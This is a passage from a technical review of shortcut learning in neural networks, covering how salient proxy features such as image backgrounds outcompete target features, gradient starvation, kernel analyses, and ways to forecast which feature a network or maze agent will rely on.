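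> reliance = |average of decision × sign(z_s)| − |average of decision × sign(z_c)|
>
> shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

A classifier that follows only the proxy has a reliance of +1, and one that follows only the target feature has a reliance of −1.

The optimal classifier uses the proxy less than one might expect, because the two features tend to be wrong on the same examples (the correlation within each class is 0.6). Its weight on the proxy reaches zero when the proxy is right about 78% of the time. When the proxy is right 85% of the time, the optimal classifier's reliance is roughly −0.7. A network that used both features equally would then have a shortcut bias of about 0.7, so a positive bias means the network uses the proxy more than is optimal, not necessarily more than the other feature.

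In the main experiments, Hermann and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 3,200 examples. When both features were right 90% of the time, the network favoured the more amplified one. If the proxy was amplified enough, the network could favour it even when it was less reliable than the other feature. One network they show in detail had a bias of 0.53.

The size of the bias depended on the architecture. Deeper networks were more biased when the proxy was right 85% of the time and 64 times as amplified as the target feature. When the two features were equally predictive and the proxy was 32 times as amplified, networks with nonlinear ReLU or tanh units were more biased than a linear network of the same size. Linear networks with one hidden layer were relatively unbiased, but adding nonlinear units to that layer was enough to produce a bias. The researchers' mathematical analysis of networks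 with one hidden layer is consistent with this.

Hiding the target feature behind more layers of nonlinear transformation also made networks lean towards the proxy, even when both had the same amplification.

An image version tested the effect of object size. Each picture contained a circle and a square in random positions, and the colour of each depended on its hidden number. The circle, the proxy, covered 400 to 2,000 pixels, or about 0.8% to 4% of the picture. When the two shapes were equally predictive, an 18-layer convolutional network (ResNet-18) relied more on the circle as it grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the bias towards it persisted even when it was less reliable. This is a cleaner test of salience than the dataset of digits and vehicles, because the two objects had the same rule from colour to label and differed only in size. The effect of size may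 also explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying this problem, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes how models trained on such images often rely on the background, which gives high training accuracy but doesn't solve the intended task.

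Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 1,200 of these images. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. If the background matches the label 95% of the time, it doesn't match in about 60 of the 1,200 images. They then tested the network on 1,000 images whose background matched the bird and 1,000 whose background didn't.

As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on the matching images and fell sharply on the others. The optimal classifier was far less sensitive to the same change, so the network was giving the background more weight than its reliability justified. The researchers concluded that the background was more available than the bird. A second dataset, of celebrity faces, showed the same pattern when the network had to predict whether someone had labelled a face "attractive" and the unintended feature was a smile.

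This inference is indirect, since it takes whatever predictivity can't explain and attributes it to availability. So the researchers went on to change the availability of the background directly, training at least 500 networks for each kind of change:

| Change to the training and test images | Accuracy on birds against the wrong background |
|---|---|
| Make the bird larger, which leaves less background | rose |
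| Remove some of the eight background squares around the bird | rose |
| Turn the background grey | rose |
| Blur the background by removing fine detail | rose |
| Add random noise to the background | rose |

Networks relied more on the bird when the background was equally predictive but harder to use, and they used the background when it was clear and informative. Maps of the pixels that influenced each decision support this. These pixels lay on the bird when birds were at 80% of full size, and mostly on the background when birds were at 40%.

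Making the bird larger makes it easier to see but also shrinks the background. The other manipulations left the bird unchanged, but their strongest versions also destroyed information. Removing all eight background squares, for example, left the network nothing to learn from the background, so it eliminated the proxy's predictivity along with its availability. Milder versions, such as grey backgrounds, are better evidence that ease of detection matters by itself, although removing colour may also remove information that helps to tell water from land.

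### Reading predictivity as a dose

As in CoinRun, making a proxy less predictive adds disambiguating data. If the target feature is always right:

> α = 1 − predictivity of the proxy

Each result can then be read as a set of curves of reliance against α, one for each level of availability. Hermann and colleagues' vector and Waterbirds experiments both provide such curves. Reliance on the proxy falls as α rises, but at the same α, models rely more on a more available proxy. A more available proxy would therefore need a larger α to reduce reliance to any level a designer is willing to accept.

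The formula doesn't hold exactly when the target feature is noisy. In the vector experiment, the target feature was wrong in 10% of examples, and in some of those the proxy was right. Such examples are evidence for the proxy. The proportions follow from the bell curves and their correlation:

| Experiment | Proxy's predictivity | Examples where only the target feature is right | Examples where only the proxy is right | Outcome |
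|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues, colour against shape | 100% | none | none | networks used colour |
| Shah and colleagues, simple feature less reliable | 95% | 5% | none | networks used only the simple feature |
| Hermann and colleagues, equal predictivity | 90% | about 6% | about 6% | networks favoured the more amplified feature |
| Hermann and colleagues, 64-fold amplification | 85% | about 10% | about 5% | networks used the proxy more than was optimal |

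At 85%, then, a third of the conflicts supported the wrong feature. With 3,200 training examples, about 320 favoured the target feature and 160 favoured the proxy. The disambiguating fraction in the game experiments is cleaner because no game level rewarded the proxy at the expense of the intended goal.

The noise also means that the vector results don't directly give a threshold fraction. The best policy in a game goes to the cheese regardless of the dish, but the best classifier in this experiment usually gives the proxy some weight, so a designer would have to decide how much excess reliance on it to accept. Accuracy on birds against the wrong background is closer to what the game experiments measured, and a threshold could be the smallest α at which that accuracy exceeds, say, 90%. Hermann and colleagues didn't define such a threshold.

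The vector experiment also didn't test small enough fractions. Its proxy was never right more than 90% of the time, which means at least 6% of examples favoured the target feature. The thresholds in the grid-world games lay between about 0.1% and 10%, mostly below that 6%. The experiment shows that a more available proxy can keep its influence at fractions that were more than enough in the dish game, but not how the curves behave near 1%.

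The largest difference is that a classifier gets the right answer to every conflict example, while an agent has to find it by acting. Let q be the share of disambiguating levels in which the agent reaches the intended goal. The share of all levels that show it the right answer is then:

> α × q

Suppose α, the share of training levels that are disambiguating, is 1%. If the proxy is only slightly prominent and the agent still reaches the cheese in half of those levels, it gets evidence that the cheese earns reward in 0.5% of all levels. If the proxy is very prominent and the agent reaches the cheese in only 5% of them (q = 5%), that falls to 0.05%. A classifier learns from the full 1% in both cases. Making the proxy more salient should therefore increase the data an agent needs by more than it increases the data a classifier needs, so the curves for image classifiers probably understate the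 effect in reinforcement learning. Nobody has tested this by running both kinds of training on the same task.

Memorization has the opposite effect. The 60 conflicting bird photographs in the example above appear repeatedly during training, so a network can learn their labels individually. A grid-world agent keeps seeing new mazes, so it has less to gain from memorizing any of them. Classifiers may therefore need more conflict examples than agents that train on fresh levels. Which effect is larger will depend on dataset size, so a figure from one setting isn't a safe estimate for the other, although the salience effect has the same direction in both.

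In all of these designs, the researchers also chose the proxy. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) points out that most existing work assumes a single shortcut in the data, and that Waterbirds tests only the background. A real photograph contains many possible proxies, and the data might include many examples where one proxy conflicts with the label but almost none where another does.

### Larger and pretrained models

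Most of these networks were small and started from random weights. Hermann and colleagues repeated the background manipulations with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They trained only a new final layer. The network still relied more on the background when the background was clearer and more predictive. Pretraining helped, though, perhaps because the network had already learned to ignore some kinds of variation.

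Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) made a wider comparison in *Spuriosity Rankings*, measuring 89 models on ImageNet. They used the internal features of one network to find cues that accompany a class without defining it, such as water in photographs of otters. With human reviewers, they identified 630 such cues across 357 classes, then sorted each class's images by how strongly the cues appeared. A model's *spurious gap* is its accuracy on images with strong cues minus its accuracy on those with weak cues.

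All 89 models did worse on the images with weak cues. The gap was largest for CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, so broader training data had not removed the problem. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images had the smallest gap. The models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, and Wang and colleagues concluded that training data matters far more than training method. This fits the idea that the amount of conflict in the data drives reliance, but the study didn't vary that amount. Part of the gap may also have nothing to do with a proxy, because an otter on land may be harder to recognize. In a few classes the gap ran the other way, because the cue was more strongly associated with a different class.

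Retraining only a model's final layer on images with weak cues closed much of the gap, with little loss of overall accuracy. The earlier layers must therefore already have contained enough information about the objects themselves, and the final layer had been giving too much weight to the cues. For a pretrained model, the disambiguating data may only need to change how the model weighs features it can already detect.

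These measurements are several years old. The 2025 ICLR *Workshop on Spurious Correlation and Shortcut Learning* still described reliance on such patterns as a persistent challenge, but its announcement contains no measurements. The 89-model comparison shows that large pretrained models rely on shortcuts too. The evidence that availability changes this reliance when predictivity is fixed extends only as far as the frozen ResNet-50, and no published study is known to have varied both qualities in a current large image model.

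## Why does training favour the easier feature, and what does that imply for the amount of data?

Game-playing agents, language models and image classifiers all tended to rely on an easily detected proxy, even when some of their training data contradicted it. Much of this tendency comes from how gradient descent adjusts a network.

Suppose a network has one weight on the proxy and another on the target feature, both starting at zero. The same error updates both weights, so the weight with the larger input changes faster. The output multiplies each weight by its input, so after the first step a feature that is twice as strong contributes four times as much.

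Once the network gives the right answer on most examples, their errors and gradients are close to zero. Only the conflict examples still have large errors, and if they make up 1% of the data, they have little effect on the average update. The target feature is still informative, but the ambiguous examples no longer push the network to use it.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network to tell low handwritten digits from high ones on Colored MNIST, where the digits are tinted red or green. In this dataset, 90% of the low digits were one colour and 90% of the high digits were the other. The network learned the colour rapidly, and the digit became dominant only later. Colour was the larger signal in the raw images, accounting for about 25% of the variation, compared with about 17% for the digit class.

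### Gradient starvation

*Gradient starvation* occurs when one feature has already reduced the error and this slows the learning of another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a frequent feature that slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it formally in terms of feature strength. They discuss a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess, although the book still contains the information it would need.

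In their definition, each feature has a strength, s, and the network has a response to it, z, which measures how much its outputs depend on that feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if:

> dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

The star marks the value at the end of training. Making feature 1 stronger therefore lowers the network's final response to feature 2, even though feature 2 hasn't changed. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens when the two features partly occur in the same examples and feature 1 is the stronger. The proof assumes a two-class task, a very wide network that behaves like a linear function of its weights, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a network for giving the right label a low probability.

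The effect appeared in a small network trained to sort points in a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and a different architecture didn't bring the curved boundary back.

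Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. This stops the network from becoming extremely confident from one feature, so the other features keep receiving some gradient. They tested a version of it on celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the proxy was gender. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the 162,000 training images. Ordinary training classified 40% of them correctly. The new penalty raised this to 83%, but average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The fraction of disambiguating examples needed therefore depends on the loss function too, although the researchers had to tune four settings to get this result.

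A second test, on Colored MNIST, provides weaker evidence about ease of learning. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label in only 75% of training images, while colour matched it in 80% to 90%. A network could therefore have followed colour because it predicted the training labels better, whether or not it was easier to learn.

Starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature still holds after training, ignoring the weaker ones may protect a network from overfitting.

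### A worked example

The following model is an illustration made for this text, not a published result. Each example has a label, y, which is +1 or −1. The network receives two numbers:

- The target feature is b × y in every example.
- The proxy is a × y in most examples and −a × y in a small fraction α, with a greater than b.

The network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at zero, and training minimizes the squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

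Let u be the target feature's contribution towards the right answer and v the proxy's. The output is u + v on ambiguous examples and u − v on conflict examples, where 1 is exactly right and a negative number is the wrong class. Training changes the contributions as follows:

> du/dt = b² × [(1 − α)(1 − u − v) + α(1 − u + v)]
>
> dv/dt = a² × [(1 − α)(1 − u − v) − α(1 − u + v)]

At first the ambiguous examples dominate both equations, because α is small. The contributions grow in the ratio b² to a² until u + v is close to 1. The proxy's share of the output is then a² / (a² + b²), and the answer on conflict examples is:

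> (b² − a²) / (a² + b²)

The network's output on the conflict examples is negative, so it gets them wrong. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the output is −0.6. If α is 1%, the mean squared error has already fallen from 1 to about 0.026.

The rest of the learning is much slower. The ambiguous examples keep u + v near 1, while the conflict examples gradually raise u and lower v. The answer on conflict examples becomes:

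> 1 − [2a² / (a² + b²)] × e^(−kt), where k = 4αa²b² / (a² + b²)

It changes from wrong to right at about:

> t = (a² + b²) / (4αa²b²) × ln[2a² / (a² + b²)]

With b = 0.5 and α = 1%, this takes about 59 units of time, whereas the first phase takes only a few. Solving for α gives the threshold fraction for a given training time, here with a = 1:

| Strength of target feature (b) | Answer on conflict examples after the first phase | α needed in 100 units of time | α needed in 1,000 units |
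|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 0.25 | −0.88 | 2.7% | 0.27% |

### What the example implies about data and time

For given strengths, the required fraction α is inversely proportional to training time, so training ten times as long cuts it to a tenth. Any α above zero is enough if training lasts long enough. The dish game roughly fit this pattern, with 7.5 times as much training lowering the threshold from about 1% towards 0.1%.

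The example also suggests that the relative salience of the two features doesn't determine the threshold on its own. For a faint target feature, halving b roughly quadruples the α needed, and the formula sets no upper limit on this effect. But strengthening the proxy while the target stays the same has a limited effect. Marking the dish in D identical grids corresponds to a² = D and b = 1. With 100 units of time, the threshold is about 0.14% for three grids, 0.16% for six and 0.17% for 24, and it never exceeds about 0.173%.

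Real training may not level off like this. A stronger proxy requires a smaller step size to keep gradient descent stable, so the same amount of training time takes more steps.

The loss function also affects how fast the proxy's influence fades. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied training with exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy, on tasks where the target feature is always right. They proved that when nothing else favours the proxy, its contribution relative to the target feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1 / ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly for a more predictive proxy. Early updates build up the proxy's weight, and the gradients then become too small to correct it quickly.

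When both features have a strength of 1, the equations have an exact solution, in which the output is ln(1 + 2(1 − α)t) on ambiguous examples and ln(1 + 2αt) on conflict examples. With α = 1%, the proxy contributes 66% as much as the target feature at t = 100, 30% as much at t = 10,000 and 19% as much at t = 1,000,000. The network classifies conflict examples correctly throughout, but at t = 100 it would get them wrong if the proxy were about 1.5 times as strong as in training.

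Nagarajan and colleagues also tested whether the share of conflict examples matters when the set of distinct examples stays the same. They made two copies of each image and added a proxy that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the proxy, so the share of conflict examples matters as well as their number.

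### When the network memorizes the conflict examples

In the worked example, the network can correct its errors on conflict examples only by using the target feature more. A deep network can also memorize those examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes how networks with more parameters than they need can reach zero training error by using the proxy for most examples and using noise in the inputs to memorize the rest. Its hypothesis is that training favours whichever solution requires memorizing the fewest examples. In its simulations, models used the proxy and memorized the exceptions only when the exceptions were a small fraction of the data. They were also more likely to use the proxy when it was less noisy than the target feature.

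*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorization to a small share of a network's neurons. These neurons strongly affect training accuracy on conflict examples but have little effect on the rest. The network gets the conflict examples right in training but does poorly on new ones.

Adding memorization to the worked example changes what the threshold depends on. Suppose each example also has a detail of strength m that no other example shares. All the conflict examples push the target feature's weight in the same direction, but each one's private detail can correct only that example. If the dataset is much larger than m², the network gets new conflict examples right only if the number in training exceeds about:

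> m² × (a² − b²) / (4a²b²)

With m = 10 and a = 1, the threshold is about 6 examples for b = 0.9, 75 for b = 0.5 and 375 for b = 0.25. Longer training doesn't help, because once the network has fitted every example, no error remains to drive further learning. In this case the threshold is a number of examples, not a fraction of the data. The fraction and the training time probably matter more for agents that train on fresh levels, because they have little to memorize.

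Weight decay has a similar effect, because it limits how far the target feature's weight can grow. If the penalty has strength c, α must exceed about c × (a² − b²) / (4a²b²), however long training lasts. With c = 0.01, that is about 0.06%, 0.75% and 3.75% for the same three values of b. Any α is therefore eventually enough only when there is neither weight decay nor memorization.

Nagarajan and colleagues found another reason why long training may not be enough. In the image datasets they studied, a linear classifier needed larger weights to separate more examples. Very long training leads to the classifier with the smallest weights that separate every example by a fixed margin. Often that classifier uses the proxy for most examples and fits the few exceptions separately.

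Let R be the size of the weights needed to separate only the conflict examples by the target feature, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples that way. For a proxy of strength 1, the classifier's weight on the proxy is at least 1 − 2√R. If R is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the proxy changes the output by at least 1.2. This is enough to misclassify an example that had exactly the required margin of 1.

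### When behaviour determines the data

The worked example also assumes that every conflict example shows the network the right answer. A reinforcement learning agent gets that evidence only on the disambiguating levels where it reaches the goal. If those are a share q of all disambiguating levels, a rough correction is to replace α with α × q. With b = 0.5 and q = 5%, the threshold for 100 units of time rises from 0.6% to about 12%.

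A stronger proxy lowers q, so it can keep raising the threshold even where the formula for supervised learning levels off. If the agent stops exploring, q may fall to zero, and the agent then receives no evidence about the goal however long it trains. The correction is only approximate, because reinforcement learning doesn't minimize a squared error against known answers.

### What the neural tangent kernel adds

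The neural tangent kernel allows a similar analysis for datasets with many features. It is a table, K, whose entry for each pair of training examples measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on the other. In a very wide network, this table hardly changes during training, so researchers can use it to work out what the network will learn first.

The table's eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the dataset. With squared error, the part of the error that matches a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. The worked example with b = 0.5 and α = 1% has two patterns, and the eigenvalue of the one that fits the ambiguous examples is over 150 times as large as that of the one needed to correct the conflict examples.

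*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* contains proofs for linear networks trained on data that forms clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the features that characterize them sooner. These features also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to each other, the network's final weight on a cluster's direction has size:

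> πM / (σ² + πM²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, M is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the average variation within clusters. If M = 1 and σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83, and one with 2.5% gets 0.20. If σ² is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96. Rare conflict examples therefore have much less influence when the examples within each cluster vary a lot, and longer training doesn't remove this difference.

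As the output penalty used in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces, which still favours the larger clusters. Preventing overconfidence therefore can't be a complete remedy.

They also use the kernel to measure availability. Let g be the list of +1 and −1 labels that a rule assigns to the training examples. Its availability is:

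> gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared labels and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries. The score is high when the examples that the rule labels alike are also the ones where training on one affects the other most.

The score rose as expected when the researchers enlarged a patch in the corner of digit images from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. It also changed with pretraining. In a dog-versus-cat task where most cats were dark and most dogs were light, a ResNet-18 without pretraining had a higher score for the shortcut than for the true label and relied on the shortcut. Pretraining on ImageNet, which contains dogs and cats, reversed both results.

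The evidence from Waterbirds and the celebrity faces is less convincing. The researchers chose the shortcut label from the trained network's own predictions, so the network's preference for it is not surprising. For Waterbirds, this label agreed with the true one 98.7% of the time, so the two differed on only about six or seven of the 500 images used to measure availability. With cross-entropy loss, the average difference in availability across five runs was 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045.

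Two labels that nearly always agree must have nearly equal availability. In the worked example with b = 0.5 and α = 1%, availability is 0.998 for the proxy and 0.975 for the target feature, yet the proxy supplies 80% of the output after the first phase. A small difference in availability can therefore correspond to a large difference in behaviour, but such a small difference is hard to measure reliably.

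The proofs cover only linear networks on idealized clusters, and the result on learning speed assumes infinitely wide networks. Moving a cluster's centre farther from zero also raises its eigenvalue while reducing its final weight, so the kernel may not show which feature has more influence after training. The score can also miss a proxy when there are several. In a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, a network without pretraining first classified every bird as a landbird, which was right for 78% of the images. The background was less available than the true label, but the network's predictions ended up closer to the background.

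### A prediction about batch size

The kernel analysis describes training on the whole dataset at once, whereas most networks train on small random batches. Li and colleagues study the difference using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population. They treat each training example as a player whose strategy is to strengthen either the part of the network that detects the shortcut or the part that detects the target feature. Under their assumptions, every example ends up strengthening the shortcut detector when training uses the full dataset, and the target-feature detector when it uses small batches.

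They tested this on Colored MNIST and got 97.10% test accuracy with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128. The test images had the same link between colour and label as the training images, so this difference is weak evidence of how much either network relied on colour. The networks' gradients are more direct evidence, since they separated the images mainly by colour after full-batch training and mainly by digit after small-batch training. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, which fits the kernel result about variation within clusters.

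The theory assumes that the shortcut and the target feature have separate subnetworks, and it covers only supervised learning. It predicts that smaller batches should lower the threshold fraction, but no known study has tested this by varying α at several batch sizes.

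## Can the easier feature be identified before training?

In the worked example, two strengths and a training time determined the share of conflict examples a network needed. A designer who could measure the strengths in advance would know which proxies to worry about, and perhaps how many disambiguating levels to build. Researchers have looked for such a measure in networks with random starting weights, in the representations of pretrained networks, and in pilot runs that take little compute.

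Most of the resulting forecasts are for ambiguous data, where the proxy and the target feature predict the label equally well. The threshold fraction is harder to forecast because it also depends on how much less reliable an easier feature can be before a network stops relying on it.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights already carries some information about its input in its upper layers. To measure this, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, showed untrained networks images of objects in ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, then trained a linear classifier to identify each feature from the networks' activations. The more often the classifier is right about a feature, the more *decodable* that feature is.

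In untrained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers, colour was the most decodable feature, followed by shape and then texture. The researchers then trained the networks on images in which two features matched the label every time. After training, colour was still more decodable than shape when those two were paired, and shape was still more decodable than texture. The less decodable feature in a pair sometimes became harder to decode than it was before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

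This is a small test. Both forecasts come from a single ranking of three features, and guessing at random would get both right one time in four. These experiments also all used the same weight initialization, so they provide little evidence about whether another random seed would change the order.

Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments also measured the outcome as decodability rather than behaviour. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) criticises their work for analysing representations without explicitly connecting them to test performance. The criticism is fair for the image experiments, but a second experiment did measure which feature the network used.

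In that experiment, each input was 32 binary digits. The first 16 contained the easy feature, which a single layer could read. The other 16 contained the difficult feature, an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two digits is 1. Reading it requires more than one layer. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy one's reliability varied from 50% to 100%. The researchers measured how much a network relied on one feature by testing it on data in which the other no longer predicted the label.

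Before training, a linear classifier could decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the difficult one only at chance. When the easy feature was 80% reliable, the trained network favoured it over the more reliable difficult feature, as decodability would suggest. When the easy feature was only weakly predictive, the network relied on the difficult one. At 65% reliability, it learned the easy feature first, then relied on it less as it learned the difficult one.

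The two features made their errors independently, so we can work out how much of the data contradicted each:

| Reliability of the easy feature | Only the difficult feature is right | Only the easy feature is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 8% |
| 65% | 31.5% | 6.5% |

With 256 training examples, 18% is about 46 examples and 31.5% is about 81. The switch from one feature to the other happened somewhere between these two numbers, or gradually across the range. Measuring decodability before training couldn't have located the switch, because the untrained network contains no information about how reliable each feature will be.

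*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a similar pair of features, an XOR rule that a two-layer network has to learn and a linear proxy. It proves that the proxy inevitably dominates if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. This supports the forecast for ambiguous data but doesn't establish how many exceptions would reverse it.

### Decodable features that a network doesn't use

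For a pretrained network, the most developed forecast is the ratio of the two features' description lengths, which Lovering and colleagues studied. They calculated its correlation with the evidence models needed using feature pairs whose thresholds they had already measured. Measuring the ratio also requires fine-tuning on each feature alone, which is close to a pilot run.

One objection to probing is that a network may contain information it doesn't use. Researchers found in 2021 that language models trained to stop relying on a bias carried that bias in a more accessible form. Someone who used a probe to predict such a model's behavior would overestimate its reliance on the bias.

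The experiment with binary digits contains a milder case. Hermann and Lampinen could decode the easy feature fairly accurately from trained networks even when it was useless for predicting the label, but they could decode the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it. High decodability in a finished network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a feature, while low decodability is better evidence that it doesn't.

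The objection is weaker for a measurement made before training on the task. A prediction based on it only requires that gradient descent lead the model to use the more accessible of two useful features, as it did in Lovering's fine-tuning experiments. After debiasing, though, a model's representations may no longer indicate which feature it tends to use.

The result also depends on the probe. Hermann and Lampinen tested images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A linear classifier could identify either letter more than 60% of the time from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, but only about 25% of the time from ResNet-50 (guessing would give 4.3%). Accuracy also fell in AlexNet's later layers. But with the coloured objects, the three features ranked in the same order in both networks and at every AlexNet layer they tested. A more powerful, nonlinear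 classifier recovered the difficult binary feature only slightly better than a linear one. In these cases the ranking was more stable than the percentages, but forecasting a threshold would require the percentages.

Testing only one layer may also miss part of how a network learns a shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that shortcut learning was spread across the whole network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the proxy, and deep layers mostly by forgetting the target feature. A probe that finds both features in an early layer therefore can't show whether a later layer will discard one.

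### Pilot runs on one feature at a time

A pilot run trains the network itself on each feature separately, so there is no need to choose a probe. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, that networks needed to learn each cue. Symbols took by far the most, while the other cues all took fewer than 100. When a low-level cue and symbols were both present, the network favoured the low-level one. Once the researchers added false low-level patterns, the network used the symbols as well.

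The smallest-network measure of Scimeca and colleagues works similarly, and its ranking matched the order in which their convolutional network preferred the cues. A third measure, *prediction depth*, uses a simple classifier at each layer of a network to label an input based on the training examples with the most similar activations. The depth is the earliest layer after which this label no longer changes.

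Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to compare proxies with target features. Each image had one picture above another. The lower picture was the target feature, and the upper one was a proxy that matched the label perfectly in training. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the upper picture and measured the model's accuracy, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

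| Proxy (average depth) | Target feature (average depth) | Accuracy without the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| planes and cars (6.8) | clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| digits (2.2) | clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| planes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| planes and cars (6.8) | digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

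The network ignored the proxy whenever the proxy had the greater depth, and relied on it whenever the target feature had the greater depth. Accuracy on ordinary validation images was above 98% in all six cases, so it did not reveal when the network was relying on the proxy. The last row is the least clear because its result varied by about 20 percentage points over four runs. Its proxy was the easiest of all, but the difference in depth between its two features was the smallest. When two features are close in difficulty, the random seed may determine which one the network uses.

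Computing prediction depth requires a trained model. A designer who already knows which proxies to test can train on each picture set separately before training on the full task. On the full task itself, the method detects a proxy only after training has started. Murali and colleagues report that in all their experiments the proxy became visible within two epochs, as an unusual number of images with low depth. A designer could then stop the run and add data, which wastes less training than finding the problem at the end.

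Pilot runs need the same architecture as the final run. Murali and colleagues describe a task in which a white patch appears in the bottom left of every even digit and the bottom right of every odd one. A plain feedforward network learns to use the white patch's position. A Deep Sets model, which processes image patches separately and ignores their order, can't use the position, so the proxy is harmless to it.

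### Forecasting an agent's preferences from other agents

In their 2026 maze experiments, Jason Brown and Edward Young tried to predict a new agent's preferences from those of agents trained in the same game. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* calls their method *latent policy gradients*. The method replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them.

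The model gives every object a value, V:

> V(object) = φ · S w

Here φ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each colour or shape it has and a 0 for the rest. The *saliency matrix*, S, sets how fast each feature gains value. Its diagonal entries are the strengths of individual features, and its off-diagonal entries let training on one feature change the value of another. The agent's chance of going to an object is proportional to e raised to the object's value, and reaching nothing has a value of zero.

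For each stage of training, the model adjusts w to make the agent reach the goal more often, with a term that keeps it from becoming completely certain. If w starts at zero and there is no distractor, the values after training are:

> V(other object) / V(goal) = (φ′ · S Sᵀ φ) / (φ · S Sᵀ φ)

where φ′ lists the features of the other object and φ those of the goal.

Suppose S is diagonal, with a strength of 1 for every colour and 2 for every shape. For a red cross, the denominator is 1² + 2² = 5. A red object of another shape shares only the colour, so its value is 1/5 of the goal's. A cross of another colour shares only the shape, so its value is 4/5 of the goal's. Shape is twice as strong as colour but contributes four times as much, because strength affects both how fast w changes and how much w affects value.

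The goal's value settles at 1/τ, where τ measures how uncertain the agent remains. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a value of about 1.43. Given a blue cross and a red ring, this agent would go to the cross about 57% of the time, to the ring 24% and to neither 18%.

The same model explains why earlier training mattered. Suppose the agent trains on a red diamond before the red cross. Red then has 0.2 of the full value and the diamond shape 0.8, so the red cross starts at 0.2. Training on the red cross adds only the missing 0.8, which red and the cross shape split in the same ratio of one to four. Red ends up at 0.36 and the cross shape at 0.64, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 after training on the red cross alone. The real agent with this history changed in the same direction.

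The model has 57 parameters, made up of 55 adjustable entries in S, τ, and the starting value of w. Brown and Young fitted them to all 298 agents at once. Their measure of error, averaged over pairs of objects, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that every outcome was equally likely. A model with 7,152 parameters, which fits a separate value to every object for every agent, had an error of 0.092. The small model thus achieved about four fifths of the larger model's improvement over guessing.

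Predicting the results of kinds of training the model wasn't fitted to is a better test of forecasting. When the model was fitted only to agents trained on one goal, it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing. A version that considered only the last goal had an error of 0.264. A version that ignored the order of the goals did nearly as well as the full model, at 0.202, so this result is stronger evidence that earlier goals matter than that their order does.

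The fitted matrix also reproduces the odd contrast between two agents described earlier. Using the formula above with the published values, crosses average 0.75 of the goal's value after training on a red cross, and red objects 0.40. After training on a red diamond, red objects average 0.66 and diamonds 0.60. The real red-diamond agent strongly preferred red, so the forecast gets the direction right but understates the preference. With one seed per agent, it isn't clear whether the model or the agent is atypical.

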